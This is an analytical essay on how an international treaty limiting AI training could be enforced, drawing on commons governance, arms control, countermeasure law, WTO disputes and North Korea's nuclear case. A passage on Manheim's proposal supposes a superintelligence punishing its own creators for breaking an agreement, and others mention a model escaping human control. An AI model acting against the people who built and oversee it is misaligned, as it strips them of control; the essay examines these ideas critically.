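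When commoners did use graduated sanctions, they mainly targeted immediate threats. In Coevorden, 25 of the 99 graduated sanctions concerned three dangers to crops and livestock: unbranded horses, badly buried animals, and neglected fences and ditches. Under a rule of 1617, an owner who put an unbranded animal on the common paid 1 daalder. If he hadn't branded it within eight days, he paid another, and after a further warning he lost the animal. A ladder can therefore start low and still be quick. Eight days was an acceptable delay in Coevorden, though, because one unbranded horse was unlikely to ruin the town in that time.

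Experiments can separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of a village's other features. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023), people in a laboratory drew on a shared resource and punished overuse. One system used graduated sanctions, which depended on a person's record of offences, while the other was strict regardless of record. Some groups chose their system and others had to accept one. Graduated sanctions did better in the long term, but the evidence for letting groups choose was mixed.

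Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) reached a related result by simulation in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*. Graduated sanctions emerged when a simulated planner set policy for a population of learning agents. These results favour starting with mild sanctions in a repeated game, where someone who takes too much in one round has to face the others in the next, but an AI race might not have a next round.

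### Do states cheat or make mistakes?

How well lessons from villages apply to treaties also depends on why states break their promises. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom set out to violate a treaty. On their managerial view, most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the changes it promised take time.

Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help. Sanctions would have made them poorer without helping them collect the data.

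An AI treaty would produce many similar cases. Suppose it limits the computing power used to train a model but doesn't specify whether that includes the power used to generate the training data. Two honest companies could then report very different totals for the same work. A small country might miss the deadline for registering its chips because it has only three officials for the job. Asking the companies what they counted would clear up the first problem, and technical help would solve the second.

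Mild steps also help expose a dishonest state. Arland can examine each excuse Borland offers, and once Borland runs out, it has to comply or break the treaty openly. Chayes and Chayes would reserve coercion for egregious cases.

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, but the Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the border, pointing across Siberia. The United States complained for years and linked the dispute to progress on new arms agreements, without leaving the treaty. The Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Patience worked, partly because the radar stayed where it was while the two governments argued.

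A mild first response is different from no response. The Soviet Union had earlier placed other radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States hadn't reacted. Some observers thought this silence encouraged Moscow to go further at Krasnoyarsk. An early protest might have prevented years of argument over the radar there.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but doubt that it proves much, because governments may be complying with agreements that demand little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. For example, SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, and its limits closely matched what both sides already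 planned to build.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Preventing cheating on a 5% cut requires a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat to end cooperation forever can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point is that some agreements that would benefit both sides can't be sustained, however long the punishment lasts.

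The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was much deeper than SALT II, and governments broke it repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

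The managerial causes don't explain every breach of a milder treaty either. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clear and gave its parties adequate time, yet some still failed to comply, and greater political capacity didn't improve compliance. In American environmental law, Rechtschaffen (2000) found that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions.

A treaty halting the development of superintelligence would be about as deep as a treaty can get, since its signatories might otherwise be racing to build it. The managerial view probably fits most disputes under such a treaty, such as late reports and disagreements over counting, while the enforcement view fits the rare ones that could defeat the treaty's purpose.

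Oil tankers show how the two views fit together. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but it worked poorly because nobody could easily watch a captain in mid-ocean. In 1978 governments required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance became almost perfect, which Chayes and Chayes credit to a rule that officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues add that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000.

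The penalty was modest by the standards of arms control, but a shipowner could be fairly sure of facing it. An AI treaty might copy this approach by requiring a monitoring device in every large cluster and refusing chips and repairs to any operator without one. Inspectors could spot a missing device much more easily than they could reconstruct a training run.

### How large must the penalty be?

Downs and colleagues set a simple standard: the punishment has to cost the violator at least as much as it could gain. It doesn't have to match the harm to the victim. If the violator might escape, the standard becomes stricter. Let g be the gain from cheating, q the chance that the other parties detect it and carry out the penalty, and P the size of the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if

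g < q × P

Suppose a forbidden model is worth 30 to Borland, in whatever unit it uses. With a 60% chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed 50, because 0.6 × 50 = 30. That assumes Borland keeps the model even when Arland catches it. If enforcement also stops the training run, the condition has the same form as in the earlier sabotage calculation:

(1 − q) × g < q × P

| Chance of detection and punishment (q) | Penalty needed if Borland keeps the model | Penalty needed if Borland loses it |
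|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32 | 2 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 |
| 10% | 300 | 270 |

The threat of losing the model is almost enough to deter Borland by itself if the chance of losing it is 95%, but barely does so if the chance is 10%, because Borland then expects to keep the model.

The chance q also depends on whether governments would go through with the penalty, as with the television regulator. Suppose Arland threatens an air strike that would inflict a loss of 300 on Borland, but Borland sees only a 10% chance that Arland would carry it out. The expected loss is 30, just enough to cancel the gain. An asset freeze that would inflict a loss of 60 and has a 60% chance of happening has an expected loss of 36, so the milder threat deters more.

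Governments may not want the strongest penalty. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let themselves cheat when a powerful industry demands it. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise be tempted to keep penalties low enough that their own governments could break the agreement if a rival pulls ahead.

### False alarms put a ceiling on punishment

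So far Arland has punished only the guilty. Now let f be the chance each year that the other parties wrongly punish a state that complies. Honesty then costs f × P on average, and the deterrence condition becomes

g < (q − f) × P

An honest state also has to gain more from the treaty than it expects to lose through mistakes. If membership is worth b a year, it will stay only if

f × P < b

The first condition sets a minimum penalty and the second a maximum. The table keeps g at 30 and q at 60%, and sets b at 10.

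| Yearly chance of wrongful punishment (f) | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below | Can any penalty work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 | 500 | Yes |
| 5% | 55 | 200 | Yes |
| 20% | 75 | 50 | No |

In the last row, any penalty large enough to deter a cheat would drive honest states out of the treaty. The parties would instead have to reduce the number of mistakes, most obviously by inspecting before punishing.

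Penalties that end cooperation altogether are especially dangerous. Suppose Arland and Borland both comply, each has a 5% chance a year of setting off a false alarm, and the first alarm ends the agreement for good. The agreement's chance of surviving ten years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the agreement ends only when an inspection confirms an alarm, and inspectors wrongly condemn one innocent site in 49, as in the earlier example, that chance rises to about 98%.

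A temporary penalty does less damage, but it can still start a feud. Borland knows it is innocent, so it sees the penalty as an unprovoked attack and retaliates, which Arland takes for a second offence because it believes Borland is guilty. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called the result "a long echo of alternating retaliations". A ladder can interrupt this cycle by making the first response too small to be worth retaliating against and by ending the penalty promptly once the accused cooperates.

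### When there is no second round

Starting with mild measures makes sense if a violator gains a little today and suffers for it over many years. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge two cases in which persuasion fails. A purely profit-seeking firm that expects to meet the regulator only once will cheat, and fines won't deter a firm that doesn't respond rationally to penalties. For the second case they recommend incapacitating sanctions, such as taking away a licence, which prevent the conduct even if the firm isn't deterred.

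A race to superintelligence might look like the first case and call for the remedy to the second. If Borland finishes first and gains a decisive advantage, Arland may have no way to punish it. If the model escapes human control, later punishment is pointless. The penalty then matters only when the attempt fails, so the condition for a stopped run applies again. With V for the value of finishing and s for the chance that the others stop the run in time, cheating doesn't pay if

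s > V / (V + P)

With a penalty of 60 and a prize worth 30, Arland needs a 33% chance of stopping the run. If the prize is worth 1,000, it needs a 94% chance, and doubling the penalty to 120 lowers that only to 89%. When the prize is this large, Arland should spend its effort on finding and stopping the run rather than on harsher punishment afterwards.

That favours incapacitation early in the ladder, though at any site the parties can enter, switching off the chips is enough.

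Very few breaches would be decisive. A training run just over the MIRI draft's limit would produce a model weaker than ordinary commercial models from 2025. Treating that run as the last chance to save humanity would bring all the drawbacks of a harsh automatic penalty and little benefit. Drafters could set a second, much higher threshold for the emergency response and leave smaller breaches to the slow steps. Algorithmic progress would force them to keep lowering that threshold, and a cheat could try to stay just below it, but without it every counting error would be treated as an emergency.

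### Who punishes a winner?

In October, Manheim proposed a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by it (*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, 2026). The superintelligence that the violator had built would be the ultimate enforcer. If it shared human ideas of fairness and knew about the agreement, perhaps from its training data, it could punish its creators for their treachery or refuse to reward them.

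The idea requires no inspectors or council, and it addresses the one case in which other governments are powerless. It also resembles the standard Downs and colleagues set. But a loss slightly larger than the gain deters only if punishment is certain. If Borland's leaders see a one-in-four chance that their own system would turn on them, the total loss must exceed four times the gain to deter them.

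They would have good reason to think the chance was lower. Borland would try to build a system that obeyed it. It could leave the agreement out of the training data, or tell the system that Arland had cheated first. Manheim concedes that a system might serve its creators and ignore wider promises, but argues that building one would be self-defeating because it couldn't be trusted. This argument is the weakest part of the proposal, since a government that wanted to dominate its rivals would build the system precisely to have one that obeyed.

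A superintelligence that nobody controlled would be no better as an enforcer, because it might harm members that kept to the treaty as well as the one that broke it. The threat works only if the system cares about promises and is willing to act against its makers. Even then, nobody could correct it if it punished the wrong government.

Manheim expects only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems about right. Suppose Borland values success at 100 and sees a 10% chance that its system would cancel the gain and impose a further loss of 100. The expected value of success falls from 100 to 80. That is a useful reduction from a measure that requires only a public statement, but a government willing to race for 100 would probably still race for 80.

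### Low, high or several steps at once

The right first step depends mainly on how strong the evidence is, how much time remains and whether the parties can undo a mistake.

| Situation | Where to start | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A country files its chip register late | Low | A question and an offer of technical help |
| Satellites spot an undeclared data centre under construction | Low, with short deadlines | A question, then an inspection |
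| A declared data centre won't show what its chips are doing | High | Switch off the chips until it does |
| An informant reports a run in an undeclared building, with days or weeks left | Several steps at once | A question, an inspection and a temporary halt |
| Inspectors confirm a run near the emergency threshold, and the operator won't stop | High | The mildest measure that can still stop it in time |

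Skipping the mild measures shouldn't automatically mean using force. Shutting down a declared data centre by mistake causes financial loss but no deaths, so a shutdown can come before a ruling, as it does in the MIRI draft.

Running several steps at once is most useful when the evidence is weak and time is short. In the earlier example of a 30-day run at the smelter, the informant came forward on day 21 and the full ladder took until day 63. Suppose instead that Arland sends its question and requests an inspection on the same day, and that the treaty lets inspectors switch off any undeclared chips on arrival. If the vote takes one day and getting access takes another, the run stops on day 23. The chips can then stay off while the inspectors spend two weeks examining the machines and the council takes two more to rule.

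Under this approach, Borland loses the chance to correct an honest mistake quietly. That chance is one of the best reasons for starting with mild measures, so drafters would need to reserve the combined response for sites above a certain size. Borland could also refuse to let the inspectors in, although the refusal would itself be evidence. If the building is a smelter, the inspectors will find no chips to switch off, and Borland will have had an unwelcome visit.

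## Must a state wait for arbitrators or judges before it retaliates?

A wronged state usually does not have to wait for a ruling before it retaliates. General international law lets it retaliate without force, though it is liable if it has misjudged the violation. States can give up that right by treaty, as they did in world trade law, but the loser of a trade case can now block the penalty by appealing to a court that has no judges. Final rulings would come too late for most AI disputes, so a treaty that makes a wronged state wait needs someone who can order a halt to the alleged violation within days.

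Some retaliation needs no legal excuse, such as stopping chip sales that Arland never promised to make. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. The rules on waiting matter only when Arland wants to break a promise of its own.

### Suspending the treaty itself

Arland could stop honouring the treaty that Borland broke. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows this after a material breach, which means wrongly repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Conducting a secret training run would be a material breach, but filing a chip register a week late would not.

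After a breach, the other party to a two-party treaty may suspend or end it. If the treaty has more parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement. A single party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This rule suits disarmament treaties and would probably suit a limit on AI. Under Article 65, Arland must give three months' notice except in cases of "special urgency". If Borland objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement.

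This remedy is poorly suited to an AI treaty. Suspending the limit would free Arland to train a large model too, and that prospect might deter Borland if Borland expected to lose the race. But if Arland signed because it feared superintelligence no matter who built it, carrying out the threat would make Arland's situation worse.

### Breaking a different promise

Countermeasures avoid this problem, because Arland can keep to the AI limit and suspend something else, such as landing rights for Borland's airlines. The UN's legal experts set out the rules in the articles on state responsibility. These aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as existing law. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary that countermeasures exist to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. The procedure has four steps:

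- Arland calls on Borland to stop the violation and repair the harm.
- It announces its decision to take countermeasures and offers to negotiate.
- It suspends an obligation to Borland, in proportion to the injury and in a way that it can reverse if possible.
- It resumes the obligation as soon as Borland complies.

The first two steps can take place on the same day. Arland may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with Borland's diplomats. It also can't retaliate by refusing to take part in a dispute procedure that both states have accepted, since that procedure would determine whether the retaliation was lawful.

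Arland may act before giving notice if it urgently needs to preserve its rights. The Commission's example is a state that could empty its foreign bank accounts as soon as it received a warning. Arland could freeze those accounts first, and it could presumably hold a shipment of chips in port for the same reason. Under an earlier version of the rules, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000), a state could take protective steps at once but had to give negotiations a reasonable time before taking full countermeasures. Drafters of an AI treaty could revive that sharper distinction.

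Arland takes these steps at its own risk. An honest mistake is no defence, so if the building is a smelter, Arland has broken the law. In the earlier example, a refused inspection raised the probability of guilt to 61%, which still leaves a 39% chance that Arland would be in the wrong. A treaty can reduce this risk by making the refusal a violation. Arland could then retaliate for the refusal, which everyone can see, without having to prove what the building is used for.

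Proportionality is harder to judge. In 1989 Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The International Court of Justice found in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a shared river. Under the rules, a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury "suffered", and an unfinished training run hasn't injured anyone yet. Arland would have to argue that the danger counts as an injury. If the treaty listed the permitted penalties, the two sides wouldn't need to argue about this.

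Other states may not be free to join Arland in retaliating. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that states could take countermeasures on behalf of an injured one, but France's defence ministry, as Schack recounts, said a few months later that international law doesn't allow it. The Commission left the question open. Members of an AI treaty would have a good case for acting together, since a secret run would threaten all of them. A non-member that helped them by breaking a trade promise would have a weaker case.

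### The flight that France sent back

The Commission based its procedure partly on a 1978 dispute over a change of aircraft. Pan Am wanted to fly from the American West Coast to Paris, switching in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727, but France refused to approve the switch. On 3 May French police surrounded the plane at Orly airport, and the captain had to fly back to London with the passengers still on board.

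The United States offered binding arbitration the next day. Five days after that, it ordered French airlines to file their flight schedules, the first stage of retaliation. On 31 May it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights to Los Angeles from 12 July. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, and the ban never took effect.

In the award, which the United Nations published as *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the arbitrators found that the United States had been entitled to act. A state may take countermeasures while it negotiates or waits for a tribunal to form, but it must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration. Countermeasures, they wrote, should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". Once a tribunal can protect both sides with interim orders, a state largely loses the right to start new countermeasures.

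The American threat probably helped, because it set a date and came with an offer to arbitrate. But France and the United States were allies, the stakes were small, and nobody disputed the facts of the landing at Orly. Arland and Borland would be arguing about the facts as well as the law.

The case was also quick by the standards of international law. The two states took 68 days to agree on the arbitration, and the arbitrators took another 151 to decide. Even if an AI treaty saved the 68 days by naming the arbitrators in advance, the decision would come too late in the earlier example of a new data centre. Detection took 60 days and shutting down took 7, so with 151 days for the arbitrators, Borland would shut down on day 218. The model was finished on day 210.

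### When Arland has to stop

Under Article 52(3), Arland must suspend its countermeasures once two things are true: the violation has ended, and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. (A separate rule, Article 52(4), lifts this duty if the accused doesn't take part in good faith.)

Whether a violation has ended depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty bans only the training run, Borland's violation ends when the model is finished. Arland would then have to lift its countermeasures as soon as a court had the case, even though Borland would already have the model it wanted. If the treaty also bans keeping or using the model, the violation continues until Borland deletes it.

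The choice of tribunal also affects how long Arland may keep up its countermeasures. A standing court has the case as soon as a state files it, but an arbitral tribunal has it only after someone has appointed the arbitrators. That can take months, and Arland need not stop in the meantime, so Borland has a reason to appoint its arbitrator quickly.

Taking a case to a political body doesn't count, and the Commission gives the UN Security Council as an example. The MIRI draft's two-member Council would probably also be a political body, particularly when both members are parties to the dispute. Arland could complain to it and retaliate at the same time, unless the treaty forbade that.

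### Arbitrators, judges or a council?

| | Arbitration | Standing court | Treaty council |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 7 months over Pan Am's flights; 3½ years over the South China Sea | 2 years in Nicaragua's case against the United States; 11 years in *Oil Platforms* | 51 days on North Korea in 1993; about 3 years on Iran by 2005 |
| **Expertise** | The parties can choose engineers | The judges are lawyers but can appoint experts | Diplomats decide, often with advice from technical staff |
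| **Secrecy** | The parties can agree to keep documents confidential | Hearings and judgments are normally public | Meetings can be closed, but rival governments attend them |
| **Consent** | Both sides must agree, in the treaty or after the dispute starts | Both sides must have accepted the court's authority | A state consents by joining, and may have a vote in its own case |

The council in the table is the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. It found North Korea in breach 51 days after the agency demanded a special inspection. It took about three years to find Iran in breach after the public exposure of a secret enrichment site, as governments argued over whether a formal finding would help diplomacy. A council can be the quickest of the three or among the slowest, depending on what its members want.

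Arbitration is best suited to the technical and secret parts of an AI dispute. A panel could include a chip engineer, and the parties can protect secrets. In their 1978 arbitration, France and the United States agreed to keep documents that either side marked confidential out of the published record. A reluctant party can, however, delay the start by not appointing its arbitrator. Drafters could fix this with a standing list of arbitrators and a rule that an outsider appoints someone to any seat still empty after 24 hours.

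A court can start sooner than an arbitration panel because it already has its judges. Neither superpower has given the International Court of Justice general authority over its disputes, but both could accept its authority for a single treaty. Arland might still hesitate to describe its informant's evidence in a public courtroom.

### Orders before the final ruling

Each of these bodies can order provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until the final ruling. A state requesting them doesn't have to prove a violation. At the International Court of Justice, it must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the right it claims is plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. An unfinished training run fits that test well, because nobody can reliably recall a model once its owner has copied it.

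The court can act quickly. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the judges issued an order the next day. Arizona executed him that evening anyway. In 2001 the court ruled that its provisional measures had always been binding, a point lawyers had disputed for decades.

Arbitrators can't order anything until they have been appointed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore lets a standing tribunal in Hamburg issue orders in the meantime. In 2013 that tribunal took 32 days to order Russia to release a Greenpeace ship and its crew on bond. Russia boycotted the case and kept the ship until the following summer. An order that took 32 days would have come after Borland's 30-day run had finished.

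An AI treaty would need orders as fast as the one in LaGrand. Suppose Arland applies to a standing judge on day 21, when the informant comes forward, and the judge gives Borland until day 23 to switch off the chips and admit inspectors. If the building is a smelter, Borland loses very little by complying. If Borland ignores the order, it commits a second violation, which can be proved without technical evidence, and Arland can retaliate at once. But in the earlier example a threat of sanctions took seven days to work, so Borland would give in on day 30, the day the model is finished. Even with an order this quick, the penalty for ignoring it has to work faster than ordinary sanctions.

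### Rulings the superpowers rejected

The United States and China have both ignored international rulings on matters they considered vital. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. After losing the argument over jurisdiction, the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985 and later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Congress's new $100 million in aid for the Contras went ahead. In 1991 a Nicaraguan government friendlier to Washington dropped the claim for compensation.

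China refused to take part when the Philippines began arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013. The tribunal formed without it and ruled in July 2016 that China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea had no legal basis. China called the award null and void and kept its artificial islands. It let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal that October, after the new Philippine president had visited Beijing and chosen not to press the award, so the concession resulted more from diplomacy than from the ruling.

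The United States and China have, however, complied with some trade rulings against them. In December 2003, President George W. Bush dropped his steel tariffs a few weeks after losing a final appeal at the World Trade Organization (WTO), when the EU was about to retaliate against about $2 billion of American goods. China ended its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after losing a WTO case. In both disputes, the cost of complying was modest and the winner had a lawful penalty ready.

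A ruling against a secret superintelligence project would look more like the Nicaragua case. Arland shouldn't expect the ruling alone to make a superpower switch off its chips. But it might still be worth having, because other governments could cite it when their own exporters asked why they had to stop selling to Borland.

### The banana problem

World trade law has the most developed system for making states wait. A WTO member may not decide for itself that another has broken the rules and then retaliate. It must first win before a panel, give the loser a "reasonable period" to comply, and get permission from the Dispute Settlement Body, where all the members sit. Permission is close to automatic, because the body grants it unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse.

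The WTO's deadlines conflict when the loser changes its law and the winner says the new law still breaks the rules. Article 21.5 of the WTO's dispute rules sends that question to a panel, which has 90 days. Under Article 22, the winner can get automatic permission to retaliate only until 30 days after the reasonable period for compliance ends, and arbitrators should settle any dispute over the size of the penalty within 60 days of that same date. The winner could therefore lose automatic permission if it waits for the panel, but if it doesn't wait, it is asking to punish a violation that nobody has confirmed.

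The EU and the United States ran into this problem over bananas. In September 1997 the WTO adopted a ruling against the EU's import rules, and the EU had until 1 January 1999 to fix them. It wrote new ones, which Washington rejected. The WTO's *United States* (2000), a report on the dispute by the organisation's appeal judges, gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January 1999 | The WTO reconvenes the original panel to examine the new rules |
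| 2 February | The United States asks for permission to retaliate, and the EU asks for arbitration on the amount |
| 2 March | The arbitrators miss their deadline and ask for more information |
| 3 March | American customs start demanding bonds on a list of European goods |
| 9 April | The arbitrators issue their decision |
| 19 April | The United States gets permission and imposes duties of 100% |

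The bonds had to cover a possible 100% duty, so importers faced extra costs 47 days before the WTO authorised any retaliation. In its complaint to the WTO, the EU put the affected trade at $520 million a year. The WTO eventually allowed a penalty of $191.4 million, according to Raghavan in *US authorized to retaliate over EC banana regime*. The United States had therefore first targeted 2.7 times as much trade as the arbitrators thought justified. An accuser is likely to overestimate its own injury, which is a good reason to let someone else set the amount of retaliation.

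Both governments had serious arguments. The EU said that arbitrators appointed to calculate a penalty shouldn't also decide whether the EU had complied, because no one could appeal their decision and the process excluded other affected countries. The United States replied that a 90-day panel couldn't come first if the right to automatic permission to retaliate ran out after 30 days. The original panelists improvised a sensible solution by doing both jobs, ruling on the new import rules and calculating the penalty at about the same time.

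In July 2000 another panel found that the United States had broken the rules by acting on 3 March. By then the bonds were gone, and the WTO doesn't normally award compensation for past harm, so Washington faced almost no consequences for retaliating early. The appeal judges refused to settle the wider question of which procedure comes first. As Raghavan (2001) reported in *DSB adopts AB report on sanctions 'sequencing' dispute*, they called the rules ambiguous and left members to clarify them.

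The members never did. Instead, pairs of governments sign sequencing agreements. The winner typically promises to wait for a compliance panel, and the loser promises not to object later that the winner missed its deadline.

In a recent example, Indonesia asked to retaliate in March 2026 after winning a case about European restrictions on palm-oil fuel. Bahamas Trade Info's *Arbitrator to set level of trade suspension* (2026) put the request at $2.8–5.6 billion a year. The EU had already offered a sequencing agreement and objected to the request, according to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026*, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. In April the EU amended the disputed rules. The two sides notified the WTO of an agreement on 15 June, and the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* says that the arbitration over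 the penalty would have to pause.

After Indonesia's request, the parties took 88 days to settle the order of the next steps, and no new panel had yet ruled on compliance. Trading partners can absorb that delay. But Arland and Borland would have to negotiate the order of steps during a training run, when Borland would gain from every day of talks.

### Appeals to an empty court

A more serious gap opened in December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body became unable to hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, saying that the body had exceeded its powers. A panel's ruling takes effect only after the members adopt it, and they can't do that while an appeal is pending. A losing party can now stop a case by appealing to a body with no judges, which diplomats call an appeal into the void.

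A WTO official counted 25 appeals to the non-functioning Appellate Body, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States has made such appeals itself. In 2020 it lost a case to China over US tariffs, appealed and kept the tariffs. On 24 February 2026 it blocked new appointments to the body for the 95th time and, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, appealed to it over US clean-energy tax credits.

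The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 24 November, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the vacant seats on the Appellate Body be filled. The United States again refused.

The rest of the system still partly works. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases as of October. Many losing countries do not appeal. A group of members, including China and the EU, has agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. The EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) says that this arrangement covers 61 members and 60% of world trade. The United States has not joined.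 Since 2021, EU law has also allowed retaliation against a country that appeals to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. This partly restores the self-help that the WTO was supposed to replace.

The WTO's dispute system was designed to stop losing governments from blocking rulings. A government can refuse a panel only once, for example. China refused the EU's request for one in February 2026, and the EU got its panel in March. But appointing appeal judges still required every member's agreement, so one member was able to disable the system by blocking appointments. An AI treaty with strict deadlines for Borland could fail in the same way if Borland could veto the judges, the inspectors' budget or the renewal of their contracts.

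### What an AI treaty would have to settle

If an AI treaty had no rules on waiting before retaliation, the general law on countermeasures would still apply. Arland could then act quickly, but the two sides would have to argue about proportionality and timing during a crisis. Each of the questions below has caused trouble under older treaties or would probably cause trouble in an AI dispute.

| Question | A possible rule |
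|---|---|
| May a party retaliate before a ruling? | Yes, but only with measures it can reverse quickly, such as holding chip shipments |
| When must it stop? | When inspectors confirm that the chips are off and a tribunal has the case |
| Who can order a halt in the meantime? | A standing judge, within 24 hours |
| Who rules on compliance and sets the penalty? | The same panel, on one timetable |
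| Does an appeal delay the penalty? | No, but the winner pays compensation if the appeal succeeds |
| What if a judge's term ends and nobody agrees on a successor? | The old judge stays until a new one arrives |
| Does the violation end when the training does? | No, keeping or using the model is also a violation |

The first rule is a compromise between letting Arland retaliate at will and making it wait for a judgment. Holding a shipment for two weeks does limited harm if Arland is wrong. Permanently cancelling Borland's chip contracts would do much more harm, so that should wait for the panel's judgment.

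Arland should also have to pay for its mistakes, which the United States did not have to do after the banana dispute. If a judge ordered Borland to switch off 10,000 chips for 14 days, and inspectors then found that the chips were forecasting the weather, Borland would have lost about $6.7 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The treaty could make Arland deposit that sum before the judge issues the order. A government that believed its informant would pay without much hesitation. The deposit wouldn't stop a rich state from harassing its rivals, so the treaty would still need to limit how often a state could request these orders.

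## Do sanctions, chip denial and force stop a determined violator?

A judge can order Borland to stop within a day, but other governments have to deter disobedience through penalties, and they have a poor record of doing so. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Syria used chemical weapons for years after promising to give them up. Penalties built into AI chips could work much faster than ordinary sanctions if they are in place before the dispute starts. Bombing a data centre to stop an unfinished training run would probably break international law, even if a treaty authorised it.

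### North Korea: thirteen years to the first sanctions

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't accept full inspections until 1992. It then showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single round of extraction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found chemical signs of several rounds, as Fischer (1997) recounts in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. American satellite images also showed that North Korea had used trees to disguise two undeclared buildings of a type used to store nuclear waste. The dates below come mostly from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

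| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 1993 | The IAEA requests a special inspection of the two buildings | North Korea refuses, and on 12 March gives notice that it will leave the treaty |
| 1 April 1993 | The IAEA's board finds a breach and reports it to the UN Security Council | On 11 May the Council calls on North Korea to comply, without a penalty |
| 10 June 1994 | The board suspends most technical aid | North Korea leaves the IAEA three days later |
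| 16 June 1994 | The United States proposes sanctions that would rise in stages | North Korea repeats that sanctions would mean war, and former President Jimmy Carter steps in to negotiate |
| 21 October 1994 | The two countries sign the Agreed Framework | North Korea freezes its reactors, and the inspection of the two buildings is put off for years |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty the next day | In April the Council expresses "concern" |
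| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear weapon | The Council imposes sanctions five days later |

The Council's sanctions came 13 years and 8 months after the request for an inspection. The early steps worked well, since the IAEA detected the discrepancy and its board ruled quickly. The delay came between the ruling and the sanctions. China, which could veto any penalty, abstained even on the mild resolution of May 1993. North Korea's threat of war was also believable, because its artillery could reach Seoul.

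Shorter deadlines wouldn't have stopped North Korea. It may have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two by 1993, but it took another 13 years to test one. Other governments had time to act but decided the penalty was too dangerous.

The Agreed Framework did more than the threats to limit North Korea's plutonium production. North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two modern reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion, for freezing its own reactors. Fischer writes that one of these, due for completion in 1995, could have produced plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. Seven years of operation would have produced enough for 35 to 70, but North Korea never finished the reactor. Critics complained, correctly, that the deal paid North Korea to stop doing something it had already promised not to do. The deal also left open another route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, which is much harder to monitor.

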